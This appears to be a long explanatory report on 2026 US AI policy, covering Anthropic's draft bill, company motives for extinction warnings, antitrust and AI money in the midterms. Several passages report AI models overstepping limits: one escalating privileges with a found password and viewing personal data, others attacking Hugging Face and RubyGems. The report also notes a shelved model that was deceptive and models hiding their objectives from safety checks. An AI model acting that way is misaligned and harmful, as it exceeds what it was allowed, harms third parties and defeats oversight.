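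Safety groups compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. That bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

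The draft would do little harm to a startup that builds an app on another company's model. A smaller company that trains its own frontier model would have to hire an evaluator, but could do so cheaply if Bullock is right about the market for audits. Anthropic already invites outsiders to test its models, so the audits would change little for it. The draft is therefore quite a poor barrier to competitors. It would do much more to protect every frontier developer, including Anthropic, from officials who wanted to shut a model down.

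Anthropic had a recent reason to want that protection, because in June the government had forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would fail to enforce them against everyone. This self-interest shaped the details of the bill, as Yandle's theory predicts. But it differs from the self-interest Sacks and Cruz describe, since a company trying to frighten Washington into taking control of AI would not have written a bill that made control so difficult.

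Anthropic says critics misread its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said lawmakers had asked what Anthropic's published policy framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft left out provisions the company ultimately wants in law. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, so the company must have been roughly content with the draft.

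In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes, but he also said that his team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do and that he had never read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He offered not having read it as proof that the draft was not a serious push for a law, saying that in a real campaign he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. That may well be true, but the mistake was still a large one for a company with so much at stake in federal policy. In the same post he claimed a key role in passing the country's strongest state AI law, in Illinois, and Hashim lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among those the draft would have overridden.

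### Danger as advertising

A warning that a product might destroy the world is also a claim that the product is extremely powerful. Some of the industry's harshest critics on the left have long thought that this is why companies issue such warnings. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who predict paradise and people who predict doom both exaggerate what the technology can do and distract from the harm companies are already doing to workers and the public. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, complained that Coxon's statement had produced "the most hostile setting for sound public policy: mass panic", and asked why Congress didn't simply use existing laws.

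Budd suspects that AI companies create demand for security products, which is a more specific version of the charge. If a company's models are good at breaking into computers, its customers will want good models to defend themselves, and they may buy those from the same company. Such a company benefits from fear of hacking without having to invent a threat. It's harder to see why a company's fear that its AI might kill everyone would lead customers to buy its office assistant.

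The advertising theory also does not easily explain why people outside the companies give the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who has spent his career mostly in universities, gave researchers advice in October 2026 that goes against the companies' interests: "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies." Their warnings could still help the companies, as the Baptists' sermons helped the bootleggers. But the companies did not have to invent the fear, and people who don't depend on their sales would keep expressing it if the companies stopped.

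The industry has also disclosed things that an advertiser would leave out. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and looked at somebody's personal information. A model's ability to break into a stranger's computer may be impressive, but this account would not reassure a bank choosing an AI supplier. However, victims of such break-ins might have gone public themselves, so the disclosure was not entirely voluntary.

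### Shares and bailouts

Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares when its researchers raised the alarm in September. It had announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales. An investor who hears that a company's product could soon outthink humanity might expect it to earn a lot of money before then. The State of AI, a little-known site, argued in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years, because it set the company apart from its rivals. In a few weeks, however, Anthropic would have to state its view of the risks in a document signed by its officers and directors.

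In the filing it made public on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also said that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure how well they were aligned. A catastrophe might be too expensive for the entire insurance industry to cover. Mills reports that the risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with about 15,600 in Meta's filing.

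Anthropic's warning to investors that AI could destroy humanity is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Investors who lose money can sue a company over a misleading registration statement, and the executives who signed it are liable too, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Amodei had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, so leaving the subject out would have been reckless even if nobody at the company believed it. The filing does show that Anthropic told investors about the same danger it described in public.

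It is unclear whether the warnings raise the share price. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said this could lead some investors to value the stock at less. Amodei also called for slower progress in AI just before asking investors to pay for future growth. This would have hurt the share price if they believed him, but would have had little effect if they assumed that no slowdown would happen.

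Critics on the right and the left also suspect that the companies are running out of money and want the government to rescue them. Strom (2026), in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies*, made the charge for conservative readers on September 14. Wimbish and Dayen made it for progressives a day later, arguing that how fast OpenAI and Anthropic spend money could be the real reason the companies want to slow down. They noted that Altman had just postponed OpenAI's share sale. They also took Amodei's statement on television that "the government and the public need to have a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money. He could equally have meant that the public should have a say in AI or a share of the profits.

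The suspicion has some history. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips, then withdrew the remark. Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees, and Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. The companies do have very large bills. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand. A slowdown might spare Anthropic from signing more of these contracts, but it would not cancel the existing ones.

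Extinction warnings are an odd way to ask for a government rescue, because a government that believed them might let the company fail. Arguing that America must not lose to China would be a better way to get public money, and those who make that argument most often are people who dismiss the warnings. The published accounts of Anthropic's leaked draft don't mention loans or guarantees.

### Do the companies need permission to slow down?

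Sacks argues more simply that if the companies think the race is dangerous, they can stop racing. In September he wrote that the simplest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also told the companies to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, presented this as proof that the companies weren't serious.

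Sacks told Bloomberg that the companies seemed to be bargaining with the government over safety, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He said companies had a basic duty to make safe products and should not seek legal exemptions in return. He agreed on liability with Lina Khan, a Democrat and former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had said AI companies could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe products.

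A company can sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If one races while the other goes slowly, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. Accidents caused by either company hurt both, through lawsuits, lost trust or worse. Each expects to lose 10 from accidents if both go slowly, 25 if one races, and 40 if both race. Subtracting these losses from each company's share of the market gives the following results.

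| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets −5, B gets 55 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 55, B gets −5 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B slows down, A gets 55 by racing and 40 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and loses 5 by slowing down. Either way, A does better by racing. The same is true of B, so both race and get 10 each, when they could have had 40 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position would say, as Amodei and Altman did, that it wants everyone to slow down, but it would keep racing until it had some assurance that the other company would slow down too.

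The result depends on how much a company loses by falling behind. With these numbers, the trap exists only if racing alone wins more than 65 of the 100. If it wins only 55, the racer ends up with 30, less than the 40 it would get by slowing down too. The company that slows down alone gets 20, more than the 10 it would get by racing too. Sacks would then be right that nobody needs permission. The trap is more likely when customers can easily switch AI suppliers than when they have long contracts.

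The table also assumes that the companies choose only once. If they choose repeatedly, a company that cheats gains 15 the first time, then loses 30 in every later round in which its rival races in return. Even a rather impatient company might keep a bargain on those terms, but only if each could see what the other was doing, and a training run is easy to hide. There is also no later round if the winner of this one gets a lead that nobody can close. Clark has said he thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. The table also includes only two companies, but Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are racing too, which is why Budd thinks a slowdown would be pointless.

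The table also doesn't show that the companies are sincere. Suppose that AI is harmless, but racing costs a company 40 in chips, going slowly costs it 10, and racing alone wins 90 of the market. Two slow companies get 40 each and two racers get 10 each, while a lone racer gets 50 and its rival gets nothing. The companies are in the same trap and would want the same agreement, but in this case only their customers would suffer from the agreement. Wimbish and Dayen suspect something like this when they call the companies' plans to coordinate "cartelization".

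American antitrust law is meant to prevent that second kind of agreement, and it may catch the first kind too. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A claim of public safety is not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case was settled. AI companies would say that, unlike pollution controls, what they were delaying was harmful, but they would have to persuade a judge of that.

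Sacks's advice is therefore legally risky. Any company may slow down by itself, and companies can probably share safety research or agree on tests. An agreement not to build superintelligence is legally much more doubtful, particularly between two companies that Sacks calls a duopoly. His approval would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. Competitors may, however, jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all down, because the courts treat lobbying as protected speech. Both a sincere company that feared its rivals and a cartel would therefore have good legal reasons to lobby for such a law.

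Congress could settle the question by allowing specific safety agreements under supervision, but there is little sign that it wants to. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, quoted one reaction to the idea in his headline: "Are you freaking nuts". Distrust of the alternative, an outside regulator, is just as strong on the right. Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, complained that the body the companies want would really be the companies themselves. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals were still getting "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic in December.

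### What the companies gave up

Sacks can point to OpenAI as proof that a company may slow down without anyone's permission. In *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In late September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests.

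Both decisions put OpenAI at a disadvantage against rivals that release new models every few weeks, but the disadvantage was limited. The training pause lasted eleven days, and a successor to the shelved model came out in mid-November. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to be careful. Wimbish and Dayen note that its models had already attacked Hugging Face and, two months before that, the software service RubyGems. Another attack could have brought lawsuits. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the shelved model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks, which would make it a bad product even if it threatened nobody's life. The two decisions are decent evidence that OpenAI takes its safety tests seriously, but much weaker evidence that its leaders expect a catastrophe.

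Anthropic has lost more by defending a different principle. It refused to sign a contract letting the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because these could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic won most of its case in a district court in August but lost before an appeals panel in September, and it warned investors that the dispute could drive away other customers. A company that cared only about sales would probably have signed the contract. But the dispute was about how people use AI, so a company could take the same stand without believing that AI might escape human control.

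The strongest evidence of sincerity would be a long pause in developing more capable models while competitors carried on, and neither company has done this. An insincere company would not pause, but the payoff table shows why a sincere one might not either. According to Mills, Anthropic admits in its filing that its success depends largely on having the best models and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

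### Who gains from light rules

The people who call the warnings a business tactic also have financial interests. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many young AI companies, which would rather not pay for audits. Yandle's theory fits them just as well. Investors who would profit from light rules can leave the argument to people who sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases or that China will win if America hesitates.

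Sacks is the clearest case because he has been both an investor and an official. He was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with AI ties that his policies might help. Federal law generally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but allows a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect their integrity. Sacks received two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. He rejected the newspaper's conclusions, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The White House said he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets, though the public documents don't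 give the value of what he kept.

*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit. But interests within the industry differ, and Sacks's positions suit some parts of it better than others. His recommendations are close to what an investor in startups would want: cheap models from many suppliers, few rules, and no special favors for OpenAI and Anthropic. He would make the big developers liable for their products and spare the small companies that build on those products most of the cost of federal approval.

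None of this shows that Sacks is insincere. He told CBS News, for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic," and plenty of people with no AI investments would agree. He has also accepted some regulation. In the Bloomberg interview that 凤凰网 reported, he called standards for transparency and audits a good idea, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. That is stricter than Anthropic's leaked draft, which would have let the companies pay auditors who had certified themselves. But such audits would do little harm to an investor in startups, since they would apply mainly to the largest developers. A better test of sincerity would be whether Sacks supported a rule that hurt the companies he invests in, and whether Anthropic supported a bill that let the government stop its own model, Claude.

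## What did AI money try to achieve in the 2026 midterms, and did it work?

AI-linked political groups spent between $72 million and $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections. Their donors wanted to influence who would write the country's AI laws and to show other politicians how taking a side could help or hurt them. Leading the Future, the industry's main network, lost almost every close race it entered in November. The groups that wanted stricter rules did much better, but they mostly backed Democrats in an excellent year for Democrats. Neither camp said much about extinction in its advertising.

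### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future opened in August 2025 with about $100 million and a plan borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, where the super PAC Fairshake had used it in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the plan as raising a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake and once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The other, Zac Moffatt, runs a conservative consulting firm (Fortune, 2025).

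Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission, and it later added Building the Future, which promotes data centers. The network wants one federal AI law that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

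Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and Chris Stewart, a former congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. The network wants binding rules for frontier developers and hopes both parties will support them.

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it went to elections. The gift could still have freed other money for elections. If a nonprofit has set aside $20 million for public education and $20 million for elections, and a new donor pays for all the education, the nonprofit can move its own $20 million to elections without breaking any promise. Public First Action could have done this, since *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists another $30 million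 from undisclosed sources. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. Amodei also gave $1 million to the network himself, with no such condition reported.

Two smaller groups wanted to make the industry's support a liability for candidates. Guardrails Alliance raised money from AI company employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together's leaders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls both groups AI populists because they worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. On the industry's side, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future spent money supporting Republican Senate candidates.

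These networks' spending offers a test of Trump's claim that AI warnings are a Democratic election tactic. In July, the tracker Citation Needed showed that Public First had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans. It clearly favored Democrats, but a Democratic front would be unlikely to have spent nearly $5 million supporting Republicans. Leading the Future had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $9.3 million supporting Republicans, and $8 million opposing Democrats, with nearly all of that $8 million directed against one man. Its partisan balance also varied by state. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that in Texas it had spent only on Republicans by mid-March.

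Tomorrow Together fits Trump's description best. Three weeks before the vote, it announced $4 million in spending, and all six of its targets were Republicans. This is good evidence that people close to the Democratic Party thought AI could win them votes, but it doesn't show that they arranged the September warnings.

### Why the totals differ

The most reliable figures are for independent expenditures, which are money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Groups must report spending of $10,000 or more to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, they must report $1,000 or more within 24 hours, as PaidForPolitics' *Late money* explains. The newsletter Transformer's tracker adds up these reports. On November 6 it showed $27.9 million from groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups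 that want stricter rules, a total of $72.3 million.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that a rival tracker, run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two trackers probably count different groups as part of the AI industry. Including Meta, for example, adds $1.9 million that it had spent on state races, plus two committees that held $65 million and had spent none of it.

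Transformer's figure for the industry looks low. It includes $3.2 million for one Senate candidate, but press reports say Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on that candidate. Citation Needed had counted $24.7 million from the network by July, and Stan says the network then spent about $10 million on the general election. Together, that is roughly $35 million, though the two numbers may overlap. Even at $35 million, the industry's side spent less than its opponents.

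The totals for money given or promised are much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including those who wanted more regulation. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its three main super PACs had reported receiving only $75.8 million by July. The rest was probably a mix of pledges and gifts to its nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

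Adding up what Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission received also counts $20 million twice, because Leading the Future moved $10 million to each of the other two in the spring, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke the FEC's disclosure rules. The groups' next full FEC reports, which cover the end of the campaign and name late donors, were due on December 3, after the November counts.

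### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two big networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is practically certain to win in November. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a computer engineer in the New York State Assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. He was the kind of politician that Leading the Future was created to stop and Public First was created to defend.

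Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $13 million supporting him. Other groups also spent money supporting him, including one whose largest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee. Including those groups, Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, so his supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

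Some of the ads were openly about AI. One ad against Bores complained of a chaotic patchwork of state rules (WYSU, 2026). Others pointed out that a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022. One asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" (News Times, 2026). A network that wanted light regulation attacked Bores as unfit to shape AI safety, presumably because it didn't expect Manhattan Democrats to object to regulation. An ad from Public First's side said that Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written a law to deal with it.

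Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had also campaigned on AI safety, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

It is impossible to say whether the attack ads caused Bores's defeat, because Lasher was already the favorite and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into supporting him. The benefit to Leading the Future is also unclear. If it wanted one fewer vote for AI regulation in Congress, it failed, since Lasher promised to pursue the same agenda.

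Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work on policy at Google, told Rogelberg that both networks were trying to send a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who pushed AI rules without the industry's input would become a target. Public First wanted to show that they would get help, and to boast that it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Leading the Future could at least point to Bores's defeat, but a legislator who studied the race would also have noticed that writing an AI law brought him $19 million in support.

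Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The day after the primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were far from silenced. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries and one had lost, while Bores was the only Public First candidate to have lost. Most of these candidates were incumbents, who seldom lose.

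### November

Leading the Future was in trouble before the general election began. It reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway, another donor, said Conway regretted giving at all. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) argued that the summer's break-ins by AI systems had made the network's positions untenable, and that it had alienated its bipartisan donors by acting like a partisan group. By the end of the month, Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) described the network, once touted as a "death star", as flickering out. Even Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

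Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future preferred safe seats. Some of its choices were odd given its aims, such as the $200,000 it spent on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

The network's largest spending in a close race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to elect Republican Darline Graham to the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Aaron Flint lost in Montana's 1st District after American Mission spent $590,428 on him. When the network first promised to help Flint, Fox News described the district as reliably Republican. Laurie Buckhout also lost in North Carolina's 1st District.

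Gage lists one win for the network outside the safe seats, by the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida's 25th District, so she is slightly too harsh when she writes that it lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Public First had backed Moskowitz's opponent, Scott Singer. The network finished with just over $20 million unspent. Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine, about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, and all three lost.

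Public First's results split by party. Its Democrats won:

- Manny Rutinel in Colorado's 8th District
- Brian Poindexter in Ohio's 7th
- Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania's 7th
- Scott Wiener in California's 11th, which covers most of San Francisco

Wiener wrote SB 1047, the California safety bill that the big AI companies fought in 2024, so the network got a well-known champion of AI regulation into Congress after failing with Bores. Of the Republicans it backed, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Singer lost, as did Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas and Rhett Marques in Alabama. Carson said afterwards, "We showed our might," and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

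Two groups tried to punish the AI industry's friends. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's, a record Gage gives as "11 for 11". Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 losses involved ten people. Nine were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

These groups are unlikely to have decided the Ohio race. Crypto groups alone spent $64 million to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate. Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million for all six of its races, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million on all its targets by mid-October.

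### What the ads talked about

Most of the two big networks' ads in the early primaries didn't mention AI. They were about immigration, Trump and health care instead, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*. Similarly, a bank that wants a friendly senator may pay for ads about crime if they help its candidate win. Bores was an exception because he was known for AI.

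Other sponsors' ads did mention the industry, especially in the fall. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads on what it calls tech accountability in 136 federal and governors' races between July and the end of October. Democratic campaigns used them more than four times as often as Republican campaigns did. It cites estimates that campaigns spent $60 million on such ads, after Democrats and their allies had run only two that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for stricter rules and wanted to show that the message was popular, but it published its method and a link to an ad from each campaign.

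The group searched for "data center", "big tech", "tech giant", "surveillance", "online safety" and similar phrases, so its results don't show how often the ads mentioned AI. An ad about government surveillance could count, while one about superintelligence might not if it named no company or data center. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. In Alaska, for example, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola said that Big Tech's data centers were driving up people's bills. The study lists ads warning of AI's dangers among the less usual approaches, along with ads about health insurers using AI to deny coverage. It gives no count of ads about extinction.

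Extinction did come up in some campaigns outside the ads. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed published a platform in October calling for a ban on superintelligent AI, which he described as "the existential crisis of our time". He beat the Republican, Rogers, on whom Alliance for a Better Future had spent about $1 million.

Tech Oversight points out that campaigns poll and test a message before they spend heavily on it. If Democratic consultants had found in September that fear of extinction won votes, they should have run many ads about it in October. Instead, they talked about electricity bills and billionaires. This counts against the idea that extinction warnings were mainly meant to win the midterms, although a party could still have hoped the warnings would make voters angrier about AI in general and then run its ads on data centers.

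### How much the win rates prove

White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake raised its win rate by choosing easy races. Its spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races. White found that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing candidates.

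A fairer measure compares a group's wins with the number it would expect if its money had no effect. Race ratings are the usual starting point for estimating that number. If forecasters call a race a toss-up, each side has about a 50% chance, so a group that supports ten toss-up candidates should expect about five wins even if its spending changes nothing.

That would be the wrong comparison for 2026, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won most of the close races. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) reports that the main super PAC for House Democrats spent 91% of its general-election money on the winning side, while the one for House Republicans spent 4%. These are shares of money, not of races, but they suggest that a Democrat in a close race turned out to have roughly a 90% chance of winning and a Republican roughly 10%.

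The table applies both assumptions to the AI groups' general-election races. For simplicity, it treats every race as a toss-up beforehand. It leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats, as well as Wiener and Gomez, who ran in places so Democratic that a national swing made little difference. Where a group opposed a candidate, a win means that the candidate lost.

| Group and its bets | Expected wins at 50% each | Expected wins given the Democratic wave | Actual wins |
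|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future: 3 Republicans, 1 Democrat | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Public First: 3 Democrats, 5 Republicans | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance: against 9 Republicans | 4.5 | 8.1 | 9 |

After adjusting for the wave, every group finished within one win of the number expected without its spending. Public First's small surplus comes from Ricketts's win, and crypto groups had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. The perfect record also looks much less remarkable after this adjustment. If the nine toss-up races were independent, the chance of winning all of them would be 1 in 512 with even odds in each, but 39% with a 90% chance in each.

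The comparison has two weaknesses. The 90% is an average, and some seats were much harder for Democrats than others. South Carolina had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998, so Graham's defeat is more surprising than the table makes it look, and the nickname may have hurt her. The wave also doesn't explain Gomez's defeat, though incumbents in safe seats can lose for many reasons unrelated to AI.

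The other, more serious weakness is that if anger about AI helped cause the wave, correcting for the wave also removes part of the effect the table is supposed to measure. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks work on AI safety and had an incentive to claim a victory, but they wrote in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the results for Congress. The table can't show how strong the effect was. It shows only that the groups' choice of races did not produce results much better or worse than their choice of party would have.

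### Politicians who never became targets

AI money may also have affected lawmakers who were never in a close race. Kovacevich said these groups' strategies were "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". White thinks much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs.

A House member with a 95% chance of re-election might consider sponsoring an AI safety bill. She guesses that there is a 20% chance that the industry will respond with an $8 million campaign, which would reduce her chance of re-election to 75%. Sponsoring the bill would therefore lower her chance by four percentage points on average. Even that small drop may be enough to deter her if her voters have never asked about the bill. If 50 members make the same calculation and drop the idea, the industry has influenced all of them without spending anything on them. The election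 results wouldn't reveal this, because 50 comfortable incumbents would win again, just as they would if the industry had no influence.

This deterrent effect would show in what members of Congress do, such as which AI bills they sponsor and whether they stop after a campaign like the one against Bores. The early signs are mixed. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the month after Bores lost, so his defeat did not scare everyone away from AI legislation. But the bill would override state laws, which is what Leading the Future wants. The strategists who told Democrats not to antagonize the industry's donors evidently took the threat seriously.

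Guardrails Alliance is trying to create the opposite fear. It says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic", so that candidates will refuse the industry's help. Buckhout faced an attack ad about her support from an AI super PAC, and other Republicans may remember it if they are offered the same support. If a candidate quietly turned down such an offer, the refusal would not show up in the FEC's records either.

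The November results probably weakened the industry's threat, because Leading the Future lost most of its close races. But the fund says it is preparing for 2028, and it has enough money left for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

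## Did warnings about human extinction move voters?

Warnings about human extinction probably changed few votes in the 2026 midterms. Most voters opposed having an AI data center near them, and a majority called AI data centers a major factor in their vote. But when pollsters made people pick a single issue, only 1% to 3% picked AI or data centers. The complaints about data centers were mostly about bills, water and jobs. Spreading fear of extinction to win the election, as Democrats are accused of doing, would make sense only if that fear won votes.

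### Why one poll gives 56% and another 3%

A poll can measure which side people take on an issue or the issue's salience, meaning how much it weighs in their vote. An issue can have low salience even when nearly everybody takes the same side, as with littering, which hardly anybody considers when choosing a senator.

The most quoted figure on AI's salience comes from the NBC exit poll, in which 56% of respondents called the issue a crucial or major factor. Reports differ on how the poll described the issue. It is "AI and data centers" in Hiscott and Hendrycks, but "AI data centers" in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The second wording covers only the buildings. Neither mentions extinction, and voters could have given the same answer because they feared extinction, worried about electricity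 bills, or wanted a data center for the tax revenue.

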